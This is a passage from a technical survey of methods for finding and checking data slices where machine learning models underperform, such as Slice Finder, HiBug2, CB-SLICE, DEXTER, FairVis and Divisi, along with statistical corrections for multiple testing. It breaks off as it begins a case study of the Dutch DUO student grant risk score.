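The widest gaps are often in small slices, where they have little effect on overall performance and are more likely to arise by chance. Chung and colleagues considered combining size and gap in one weighted score, but decided that users wouldn't know how to set the weights. Instead, the user chooses a minimum effect size. Slice Finder keeps the slices that reach it and pass a significance test, then sorts them by number of conditions, fewest first, and then by size, largest first. With a minimum of 0.2, men would be listed before people with master's degrees and people with doctorates. With a minimum of 0.3, people with doctorates would be the only slice in the table to remain.

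Slice Finder also leaves out any slice that adds conditions to one that already qualifies. If men qualify, it won't report young men, even if the gap for young men is much wider. An auditor concerned about combinations of characteristics may have to raise the minimum until the broader slice drops out.

#### Pruning the search

A table with 20 columns and five possible values in each has 142,500 possible slices with exactly three conditions. Search programs avoid checking them all by pruning, or discarding a whole branch of combinations at once.

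The simplest rule sets a minimum slice size. Adding a condition never adds people to a slice, so if the minimum is 100 people and only 80 people over 70 have doctorates, the program can skip every slice that adds further conditions to those two. *AutoSlicer* (2022) reports that raising the minimum size greatly reduces the number of candidates. However, a minimum of 100 would hide a group of 60 people even if the model were wrong about all of them.

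Error rates can't be used in quite the same way, because adding a condition can raise or lower them, whereas it can never increase the number of errors. If a slice has 30 errors, no part of it with at least 100 cases can have an error rate above 30%, so a program looking for higher rates can skip all those parts. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) prunes by size, error and the resulting score, which makes an exact search feasible even for datasets with many features. The Apache Software Foundation's open-source implementation of SliceLine returns the top k slices on which a model does much worse than overall.

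DivExplorer, another tool for tables, examines every combination of values that covers at least a chosen share of the data. For each one, it reports how far a measure such as the false positive rate differs from its value in the whole dataset. Interactive tools such as Divisi let the auditor steer this kind of search.

### Labelling images before the search

Image collections seldom have columns for pose, lighting or background, so *HiBug2* uses GPT, OpenAI's multimodal model, to create them. It asks GPT for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It also shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ. It then fixes a list of permitted values for each attribute, and GPT labels every image.

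The fixed list helps keep the labels consistent. An earlier version, HiBug, used "young", "teens" and "12" as separate values for age, and mixed colours with "Asian" in its values for skin tone. Labels like these can split similar people across several slices and make a performance gap harder to find.

*HiBug2* skips slices with fewer than ten images. It also removes any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice it came from, since the extra condition doesn't help explain the errors. For slices with four attributes, its search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

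The search can reveal an attribute that seemed irrelevant beforehand. For example, BLIP, a general image and text model, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photograph contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

But the search can return far too many slices to inspect. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 three-attribute slices on which one model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below average. Some of these may be due to chance. If a model is right 78% of the time, five errors are enough to put a slice of ten images on the list, and about 1 in 20 random sets of ten images would have that many.

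GPT can also mislabel images. *HiBug2* argues that a few wrong labels won't change a slice's average much. This is reasonable for large slices but less so for slices of ten images, and it doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If GPT often overlooks glasses in dark photographs, the "glasses" slice will contain mostly bright photographs, and the audit could miss a failure on people with glasses in poor light.

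### Does repairing one slice improve others?

*HiBug2* tested whether each slice represents a separate problem. It took a slice of white, sitting teddy bears, found 20 more matching images and trained the model further on them.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Weak slices sharing one of its attributes | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Weak slices sharing neither attribute | 82.9% | 79.1% |

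Slices with white or sitting bears improved slightly, so the model probably has far fewer than 1,086 separate faults. Accuracy on the unrelated slices fell by 3.8 points, probably because the model overfitted to the 20 images. The experiment repaired only one slice, so other slices may behave differently.

In a larger test, the researchers added about 500 images chosen from the worst slices. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, but adding the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more data, and choosing images by slice added about two points.

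### Accurate about the images, wrong about the model

A description is plausible if it fits the failed cases, and faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Suppose a model fails to recognise faces in dim light, and most of the dim photographs in the dataset come from concerts. "A person on a stage" is a plausible description of the slice but not a faithful one, because the stage doesn't cause the errors. The model would also fail in a dim kitchen and succeed on a well-lit stage. An auditor who thought the stage was the cause might add photographs of well-lit stages to the training data, which wouldn't help.

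The methods described so far can all make this mistake, because they take their words from a model other than the one being audited. Domino uses CLIP, Bias-to-Text uses a captioning model, and *HiBug2* uses GPT. The audited model's results help to select the images or the slices, but the other model receives no information about how the audited model reached its answers, so even a perfect captioning model could only describe the images.

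Some slices may be difficult for any model. *HiBug2* compares four models that locate cars and pedestrians and finds that the worst tenth of their slices overlap by 86% on average. For three models that classify bears, the overlap is only 31%. If several models fail on the same slice, its description probably indicates what makes the images difficult and reveals little about any particular model.

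### How CB-SLICE ties the words to the model

*CB-SLICE* avoids using a separate model for the description by auditing a concept bottleneck model. In such a model, a concept encoder first estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in the image. A label predictor then chooses the class from those concepts alone. For example, the encoder might estimate the probability of "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and the label predictor might use that estimate to classify the lesion as melanoma or not.

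The auditor can change one concept by hand and recalculate the prediction, which is called an intervention. *CB-SLICE* uses interventions to find the concepts that most affect the misclassified images. If the encoder gives concept i a probability cᵢ, and the model's original prediction is ŷ, the score is

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in t-SNE.

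Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7. The label predictor treats the concept as present and gives "water bird" a probability of 0.8. Changing the concept to absent lowers this to 0.4, a divergence of 0.38, while setting it to present changes nothing. The score is the 0.3 probability of absence times 0.38, or about 0.11. If the encoder had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, the score would be only 0.004, although changing the concept would affect the prediction just as much. The score can therefore underrate a concept that the encoder confidently mispredicts.

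*CB-SLICE* averages the scores over the misclassified images in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then converts each of these concepts' probabilities c to a logit, ln(c / (1 − c)), and uses a Gaussian mixture to cluster misclassified images with similar logits. Two extra terms in the loss encourage the members of a cluster to share both the true concepts and the predicted ones, so that the encoder makes the same mistakes on them. For instance, a cluster might contain small birds that the encoder predicts are medium-sized.

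To choose keywords, the program changes each concept again, this time measuring how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest average effect become the keywords, and the program notes whether the model predicted each one correctly. A keyword helps explain why images belong to the cluster, but it didn't necessarily cause the wrong answer. To check, an auditor can set the keyword to its true value and see whether the predicted class changes.

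### What the concepts revealed

The researchers tested *CB-SLICE* on four datasets with known weaknesses.

- **Waterbirds** consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The weak groups are land birds on water and water birds on land.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts their sex. Men with blond hair are one of the weak groups.
- **MetaShift** contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The weak groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
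- **MNIST-Sum** asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The pair 2 and 2 is rare, and 90% of the images with two ones are red, so the ones without red form another weak group.

In the table, the first number in each cell is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the matching weak group. All the methods audited the same concept models.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
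|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

*CB-SLICE* did best in every comparison except one near-tie with GEORGE, but the concepts may not explain all of its advantage. It clusters only misclassified images, where weak groups are much more common. On Waterbirds, the two weak groups make up about 5% of the validation images but about 44% of the errors (estimated from the published accuracies). A fairer test of the concepts would have given every method only the misclassified images.

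The keywords can help explain a model's errors as well as name the weak groups. In one slice of land birds, *CB-SLICE* traced the errors to birds that the encoder had wrongly labelled "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so this mistake makes the model much more likely to predict the wrong class. The background does not fully explain the errors on land birds over water, because the model classified about 80% of these birds correctly.

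In other slices, the encoder got every keyword right but the label predictor chose the wrong class. This happened with images of two ones without red, because the label predictor had seen few examples of that combination. An auditor would add training images that help the encoder recognise the concepts it gets wrong, and more examples of the combinations that are rare.

The researchers also used Domino and Bias-to-Text to describe slices that *CB-SLICE* had found. For a slice of misclassified women, Domino's words included "man" and Bias-to-Text's included "native". There was no correct answer to score these words against, so such comparisons are only illustrations.

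### The price of using concepts

*CB-SLICE* works only on a model built around concepts, and someone has to label those concepts in the training data. Most models in use aren't built this way. An organisation could train a concept model on the same data as a stand-in, but the two models may not fail in the same way. In the researchers' tests, the concept models were usually less accurate than an ordinary network on the weak groups. The table gives accuracy for the ordinary network and for two kinds of concept model, one whose stages were trained in sequence and one whose stages were trained together.

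| Weak group | Ordinary network | Concept model, in sequence | Concept model, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Water birds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Men with blond hair | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The ordinary network rarely misclassified blond men, while one of the concept models got 30% of them wrong. An explanation of the concept model's errors would be faithful to that model but would describe a problem the ordinary network hardly has.

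*CB-SLICE* also can't name a concept that is missing from the list. The standard list for Waterbirds has 112 concepts, all for features of the birds, and the researchers added four for the background. Without these, the method could not have named the water or the forest. It would probably have returned whichever bird features occurred with the missing concept, and the auditor could not have told from the output that a concept was missing.

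### DEXTER: words from the model without its data

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make a classifier choose a particular class. It requires the classifier but none of its training data.

1. A language model fills in the blanks in a prompt such as "a picture of a …".
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture from the prompt.
3. The audited classifier scores the picture for the chosen class.
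4. The program adjusts the input to the language model so that its next words produce a higher score.

For a Waterbirds classifier, the words for the land-bird class were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". The words for the water-bird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of these words describes a bird, which is good evidence that the classifier uses the background. For a classifier of blond hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

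These words describe a class and don't identify the cases where the model fails. Carnemolla and colleagues form slices by using CLIP to match the words with images from the dataset, so this step does need data. A land bird whose image matches the water-bird words better than the land-bird words goes into a slice of likely failures. After retraining with these slices, accuracy in the worst group was 91.3% on CelebA and 90.5% on Waterbirds. Bias-to-Text, which uses the training data to find its words, reached 90.4% and 90.7% with the same kind of retraining.

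DEXTER can also write a report on a class. A language model captions 50 of the generated pictures and summarises what they share. To check whether the reports reflect the classifier, the researchers took visual cues from the reports on 30 classes and added them to the prompts for new pictures. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. It rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. For rifles, adding cues such as people in dark clothing to the prompts lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

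Unlike a caption, this test involves the classifier directly, but a higher score has more than one possible explanation. The prompt "a picture of a puck" produced no pictures that the classifier recognised as hockey pucks. Adding "ice hockey gameplay" raised the share it recognised to 79%. The classifier may rely on the rink and the players, or the extra words may have helped the generator draw the right kind of puck.

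The reports can also mix a real bias with others that the researchers didn't plant. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with too many men in the younger group. In the report on that group, possible biases in skin tone and facial features came first, and the excess of men appeared after them as only a "slight" focus. Raters gave the report 4.2 out of 5 on average, but they already knew which bias to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have had three suspected biases to test.

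## Checking that a slice is real

After finding and describing a slice, an auditor still needs to check whether the model would do as badly on new cases of the same kind. The high error rate may be due to chance. It is also possible that the model really does badly on cases like those in the slice, but not on everything the description covers.

### How luck produces bad slices

Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong in every group, and an auditor examines 200 separate groups of 50 cases. The average group has five errors, but the number varies. The probability that a particular group has at least ten is

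P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.025, summed over k from 10 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 50. About five of the 200 groups will therefore show an error rate of 20% or more, although the model does equally well on all of them. The worst group will typically have 11 or 12 errors. If the auditor collected 50 new cases from that group, they should expect about five.

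Even when error rates truly differ between groups, the worst slice tends to look worse than it is. An observed error rate reflects both the true rate and chance, and a slice is more likely to rank worst if chance has raised its observed rate. The effect is strongest in small slices. The standard error of an error rate e in n cases is √(e(1 − e)/n). For a rate of 10%, this is 4.2 percentage points with 50 cases and 1.3 with 500.

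Slice discovery methods make the multiple-comparisons problem worse because they set a group's boundaries after seeing the errors. Spotlight, for example, can move its region slightly to include one more misclassified case. It therefore effectively compares far more groups than it returns, and their number is hard to count.

### Scoring the slice on held-out data

The usual remedy is sample splitting. The auditor divides the cases at random, searches for slices in one part and measures their error rates in the other. Chance variation that raised a slice's rank in the first part doesn't affect its measured error rate in the second.

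The auditor needs to assign held-out cases to slices by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the model was right. If Domino uses the true labels and predictions on the held-out data, for example, it will group the errors together again, and the slice will look bad because of how its cases were chosen.

*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups with unusual performance, shows how to test a slice after it has been carried over to held-out data. It draws 1,000 random subsets of that data, each matching the slice in size and balance of positive and negative cases. The p-value is the share of these subsets with a result at least as extreme as the slice's. With 1,000 subsets, the test can't reliably distinguish p-values much below 0.001, so a stricter threshold requires more subsets.

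Splitting the data reduces statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, give an example in which the averages of two populations differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. A test on 500 records from each population detects the difference 99% of the time. With 250 from each, it does so 87% of the time, and the result is significant in both halves only 76% of the time.

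An auditor who tests slices on held-out data still needs to account for the number of tests. Testing 20 slices that have no real gaps, each at the 5% level, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests m, and accepts a slice only if

p ≤ α / m

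This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below α. The table applies it to slices of 50 held-out cases, with α = 0.05 and a normal error rate of 10%. The last column gives the chance of detecting a slice whose true error rate is 25%.

| Slices tested | Threshold for p | Errors needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 12 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 15 | 25% |

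Testing only the ten most suspicious groups on held-out data, rather than all 200 on the full data, may gain little when the groups are fixed in advance, because splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each test. If a group has only 50 cases and the auditor splits them evenly, 25 remain for the test. The auditor then needs to find eight errors and has a 27% chance of doing so, hardly better than when testing all 200 groups on the full data. Splitting is much more important when a program has shaped the groups around the errors.

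#### False discovery rate

An auditor who plans to investigate every flagged slice may tolerate a few false alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged slices that are false:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

If R slices are flagged and V of them are flagged wrongly, the share of wrong flags, V/R, can be large without any correction. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an analyst tests 100 possible correlations, ten of them real, at the 5% level with 80% power. The analyst finds about 13 correlations, of which about five are false.

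The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m

The procedure then flags the first k slices. Suppose five slices have p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.40. With α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is below its threshold, so the procedure flags the first four slices, including the second, whose p-value is above its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first.

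Slices often overlap, so their p-values aren't independent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works in large samples if each case is simply right or wrong and the comparison rate is known in advance. *SubROC* uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows for any kind of dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With 200 tests, the thresholds become almost six times stricter. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also flags groups under a limit on the false discovery rate, which it calls the false flagging rate.

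#### α-investing

These procedures need the total number of tests, which an auditor exploring a dataset often doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues argue that most visual comparisons should also count as tests, because people draw conclusions from them and use them to decide where to look next. One solution is to test the jth slice at significance level α/2ʲ, but the tenth slice would then need a p-value below about 0.00005 if α is 0.05.

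α-investing instead treats the permitted error as a budget, W. Testing a slice at level αⱼ changes the budget as follows:

- If the result is not significant, W falls by αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ).
- If the result is significant, W rises by a fixed payout, usually α.

For example, an auditor with a budget of 0.05 might test a slice at 0.02. The budget falls to about 0.03 if the result is not significant and rises to 0.10 if it is. With a suitable starting budget, this procedure keeps the marginal false discovery rate, E[V] / (E[R] + η), at or below α, where η is usually 1 or slightly less.

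Slice Finder, which searches tables for slices, uses this method and risks the whole budget on each test. Chung and colleagues chose this policy because they expect true discoveries to come early, when the program tests large slices with few conditions. But one failed test can use up the budget before the program reaches small groups defined by several characteristics, which may be the groups a bias audit most needs to check.

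### Size and uncertainty

Slice Finder tests each gap with Welch's t-test:

t = (L_slice − L_rest) / √(σ²_slice / n_slice + σ²_rest / n_rest)

L is the average loss and n is the number of cases. The tool also reports the effect size, which leaves out the number of cases. On the census data, two of the tool's slices have an effect size of 0.58, but one contains 14,065 married people and the other contains seven people who meet four conditions. If losses vary equally inside and outside each slice, t is about 50 for the married people and 1.5 for the group of seven, which gives the smaller slice a p-value of roughly 0.09 before any correction.

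A minimum slice size keeps slices with too few cases off the list. To estimate an error rate near 10% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs about 140 cases. The auditor still needs to correct for multiple tests, because some slices above the minimum can look bad by chance. If the minimum excludes a group the auditor is concerned about, the auditor needs more data on that group.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is. An approximate 95% interval for an error rate is

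e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

If a slice has ten errors in 50 held-out cases, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 9% to 31%. Compared with a normal error rate of 10%, the slice's rate could therefore be anywhere from no higher to about 21 percentage points higher.

An interval of this kind is misleading for a slice chosen because it looked worst. Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for every group at once, so they remain valid for whichever group the auditor picks. Their method resamples the cases with replacement many times and recalculates every group's gap. In each resample, it records the largest upward deviation from the original gaps, after scaling the deviations for group size. If t* is the 95th percentile of these maxima, the lower bound on a group's gap is, in the version they recommend,

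ε(G) − t*σ / √p(G)

where ε(G) is the observed gap, σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors and p(G) is the group's share of the data. The formula applies to groups above a chosen minimum share, such as 1%, and smaller groups get even wider margins. A group with 1% of the data has a margin five times as wide as one with 25%.

The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 84% of trials with 100 cases and in 88% of trials with 1,600.

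Cherian and Candès also applied false discovery rate control to COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used records of 6,781 people and compared groups formed by race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which the software wrongly labelled people as high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed.

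### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

A slice can pass these tests and still lead an auditor to the wrong description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs from COCO and planted no weaknesses in it.

The researchers chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object. This gave 60 slices, counting the random samples. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 of them, without knowing where they came from. Three students saw each slice, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

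For each slice, a student saw 20 photographs with the errors marked. The student described one group on which the model might do badly, selected the photographs that matched the description and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked photographs of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs most similar to a plain description, such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to test.

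Seventy of the 136 were correct. The table shows the results by source, along with two alternative checks. One compares the matching photographs with all photographs of the object. The other makes the same comparison but finds the matches by ranking photographs on how much better they fit the student's description than the plain one.

| Source of slice | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, different search |
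|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino came first and random errors last in every check. In the main check, Domino's difference from random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but PlaneSpot's was not (p = 0.38). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the test treated each hypothesis as independent although three students described the same slice.

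Students found slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but a slice's coherence, measured by how many of its 20 photographs matched the student's hypothesis, did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Among the tools' slices, the correlation between the two was only 0.06. When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the tools' slices overall.

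The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the tools' slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. Their descriptions all differed for 30% of the slices.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Suppose a collection has 400 photographs of people feeding giraffes. The model misses the giraffe in 80 of them, or 20%, the same rate as for giraffes in general. A program that looks for errors returns a slice of 20 of these photographs, 16 of which the model got wrong. Every photograph in the slice fits the description "people feeding giraffes", and the error rate in the slice is 80%. But the slice leaves out 316 photographs that also fit the description and that the model got right.

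A larger dataset wouldn't solve this, because the program would still favour the errors. A significance test on the slice might not reveal the mistake either. For example, if the model fails when a person's arm hides the giraffe's head, and the program has found those photographs, the slice would show a high error rate on held-out data too, even though its description is much too broad.

### Testing the description on new cases

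Checking a slice means collecting new cases that match its description, whether the model got them right or wrong, and measuring the model's performance again on those cases. The person who decides which cases match shouldn't know the model's results.

A slice's description has to be precise enough for someone else to apply. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers in the user study required at least one person in the photograph, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They also suggest looking for counter-evidence, such as cases that fit the description but that the model handled correctly.

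The method of finding cases can bias the result. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* reports that the model recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked highest, probably because CLIP ranks clear, typical views higher. For five trial descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photographs was 47% with one search method and 30% with the other. The study also took its matching photographs from the same collection that the tools had searched for slices, so it may have counted some of the original errors again. An auditor can avoid both problems by labelling every case in a fresh random sample.

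For text, a language model can do much of this labelling. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which turns a description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. SemSlicer can find comments that refer to Muslims in other words, which a keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss. However, it also included a comment that mentioned only Turkey, which not everyone would count. Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70.

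The researchers then compared the audited model's accuracy on each slice with its overall accuracy, using Fisher's exact test. If N cases contain E errors in total, the probability that a random set of n cases contains exactly k of them is

C(E, k) × C(N − E, n − k) / C(N, n)

Adding up the probabilities for k or more errors gives a one-sided p-value.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members were already known. The audited models did significantly worse on seven of them, each containing texts about a particular group of people, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. SemSlicer identified all seven, even though its labels were far from perfect. It also wrongly flagged one slice, texts about gay people. The audited model's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice but 63.8% on the texts SemSlicer selected. Labelling mistakes can therefore create an apparent gap in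 accuracy if they coincide with the audited model's mistakes.

Sometimes the available data contain too few matching cases to test a description, as with the 44 hypotheses that the user study couldn't test. Zhang et al. note that statistical analysis may miss failures that are underrepresented in the evaluation data. The auditor then has to collect or create more cases, or report the description as untested.

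A check may also lead the auditor to change the description. In a case study by Yang and colleagues, a researcher asked for texts about gender and found that many merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances, so they asked for those instead. Each revised description is a new hypothesis, and checking it on the same data counts as another test.

Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven machine learning engineers at a technology company for *VibE* and found that the engineers seldom checked their ideas about why a model failed. They usually went straight to changing the model, the data or the performance measure.

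The participants in the user study were students looking at familiar objects, and a radiologist examining X-rays might form better hypotheses. The tools date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may return slices that are easier to interpret correctly. But two later evaluations with users were small, and neither counted how many of the users' descriptions were correct. Yang and colleagues worked with one researcher, and Yuan and colleagues interviewed experts in three case studies.

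## Whole audits: interactive tools and the Dutch student grant case

Interactive tools let one person move back and forth between the steps of an audit, such as finding a suspicious group, comparing it with others and looking at who is in it. FairVis, Visual Auditor and Divisi do this for data in tables.

### FairVis

*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. The user supplies a table, the true outcomes and a model's yes-or-no predictions. A script turns each feature into 0s and 1s, one digit for each possible value, and uses k-means to group the rows into as many clusters as the user chooses.

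To describe cluster k, FairVis calculates the entropy of each feature i:

S(k, i) = −Σ (N_kv / N_k) log(N_kv / N_k), summed over the values v of feature i

N_k is the number of people in the cluster, and N_kv is the number of them with value v. If 99 of 100 people in a cluster are men, the entropy of sex is about 0.06. If the same 100 people are spread evenly over four levels of education, the entropy of education is 1.39. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, each with its most common value. Low entropy means the members are alike on that feature, but they may be no different from everyone else. If 90% of the people in the whole table were born in the same country, country of birth will rank high in most clusters.

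Users can sort the clusters by any of ten measures, such as accuracy or false positive rate, and hide small clusters. They can also tick features, such as race and sex, to create a group for every combination of values. Each group appears as a line on a scale for each measure, next to the average for the whole dataset. A side panel compares two groups in detail, including how common the true outcome is in each.

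Cabrera and colleagues describe how a data scientist might use FairVis to audit the COMPAS reoffending scores. She groups the data by race and sex and sees that the false positive rate is 43% for African-American men and about 29% overall. The side panel shows that almost 60% of African-American men in the data reoffended, compared with just over 40% of white men. She has to decide whether this difference justifies the higher false positive rate, and concludes that the model needs changing.

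She then turns to the clusters. Those with the highest false positive rates contain mostly African-American men, but the fifth contains 249 people, mainly white women charged with a felony, a group she had not considered. Its false positive rate is 39%. About 137 of its members did not reoffend, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 31% to 47%, before any correction for choosing the group from a ranked list. FairVis has no significance test, so the user has to judge whether such a group is large enough to take seriously.

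FairVis can also look for groups with a similar mix of features. If two groups differ mainly in marital status and the model does much worse on one, marital status may be important. If it does equally badly on both, the problem may affect a broader group.

The tool clusters with plain k-means, so it can miss a group on which the model fails. Cabrera and colleagues illustrated the tool with two scenarios and left it to later work to test whether the suggested groups match those that users find important.

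### Visual Auditor

Slice Finder, the program that searches tables for combinations of conditions with a high loss, can return more than a hundred slices. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws these slices instead of listing them. It runs Slice Finder with a limit of two features per slice and shows each slice as a circle. Larger circles contain more people, and darker ones have a worse loss relative to the whole model. Slices with similar definitions appear close together.

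In another layout, lines connect slices that share many people. The user can hide small slices, keep only those that involve chosen features, or switch to slices on which the model does unusually well. The user then decides which slices to investigate and whether several connected slices reflect the same problem. A group that takes three characteristics to define can't appear as its own slice.

Four data scientists and engineers tried the tool in one-hour sessions. All four worked at Fiddler AI, which also employed some of the tool's developers. One looked for densely connected circles, hoping to find a broader group where fixing it would improve several slices at once. They rated the tool 6.75 out of 7 on average for helping them understand model bias. The study did not test whether their conclusions about the models were correct.

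### Divisi

Searches like Slice Finder's become slow when a table has hundreds of features. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) uses an approximate search fast enough to repeat during an audit.

By default, Divisi picks 100 rows at random and considers only rules that fit at least one of them. For each row, it scores every single condition that the row meets, keeps the best 50 on each criterion, and tries adding a second condition and then a third. If a group contains a share p of the rows, the probability that at least one of n sampled rows belongs to it is

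1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 sampled rows, the chance of sampling at least one row from a group is 63% if the group makes up 1% of the data and over 99% if it makes up 5%, however large the table is. The user can also sample only from the model's errors, and the chance then depends on the group's share of the errors. A group with 1% of the cases but 5% of the errors then has a 99% chance of being sampled, although the search may still discard its rule. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to about 100 times faster than an exhaustive search.

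Divisi searches one part of the data and displays results from another. It shows no p-values, because Sivaraman and colleagues consider fixed thresholds less suitable for exploring several measures at once.

The user decides how much weight to give to a group's error rate, its share of all errors, its size and the simplicity of its rule, and Divisi reorders the list immediately. The user can also switch off one condition to see what it contributes. In a demonstration, the researchers looked for language model prompts whose two recorded answers were both unsafe. Both answers were unsafe for 84% of prompts that contained a word like "enforcement" and a word like "law". Removing only the "law" condition lowered this to 80%, while removing only the "enforcement" condition lowered it to 52%, so references to enforcement seem to matter more.

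A t-SNE map shows how the selected groups overlap and which errors they leave out. The user can circle an area of the map and search for rules that describe it. Because a rule defines each group, a distorted map can't create a false group by itself, but it can still lead the user to search an unhelpful area.

### How 13 data scientists used Divisi

Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists think aloud while using Divisi on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. In sessions of about an hour, the participants looked for groups of dissatisfied passengers, and then for groups whose satisfaction a model often predicted incorrectly.

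Nine of the 13 had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a tool made for the purpose. Five mentioned writing their own filters, which limited them to features they already suspected. Three had used clustering and found it cumbersome to work out what each cluster contained.

With Divisi, participants could start from a ranked list of rules. Four had expected flight delays to be a major cause of dissatisfaction, but delays seldom appeared in the list. One of the four then wrote a rule for long delays to compare the passengers it covered with the groups Divisi had found. Eight participants noticed that the model was often wrong about customers outside the airline's loyalty programme.

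They also changed the rules to test how features combine. One participant switched between economy and business class and concluded that in-flight service mattered less to economy passengers. Nine participants used the map, six of them to remove groups that covered nearly the same passengers. Without the map, one participant would have thought the chosen groups were representative, but it showed that they left out many of the errors.

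Eight participants said Divisi would make it faster and easier to narrow down which features to examine. But the researchers chose the data, observed only one session and had no comparison tool, so the study does not show whether Divisi changed anyone's work afterwards or led to more accurate conclusions. Five participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or to correlated features, and Divisi did not help them test this.

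### The student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it without living at the address they gave. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to check, and more than 350,000 students received one. The score came from a fixed rule, with no machine learning:

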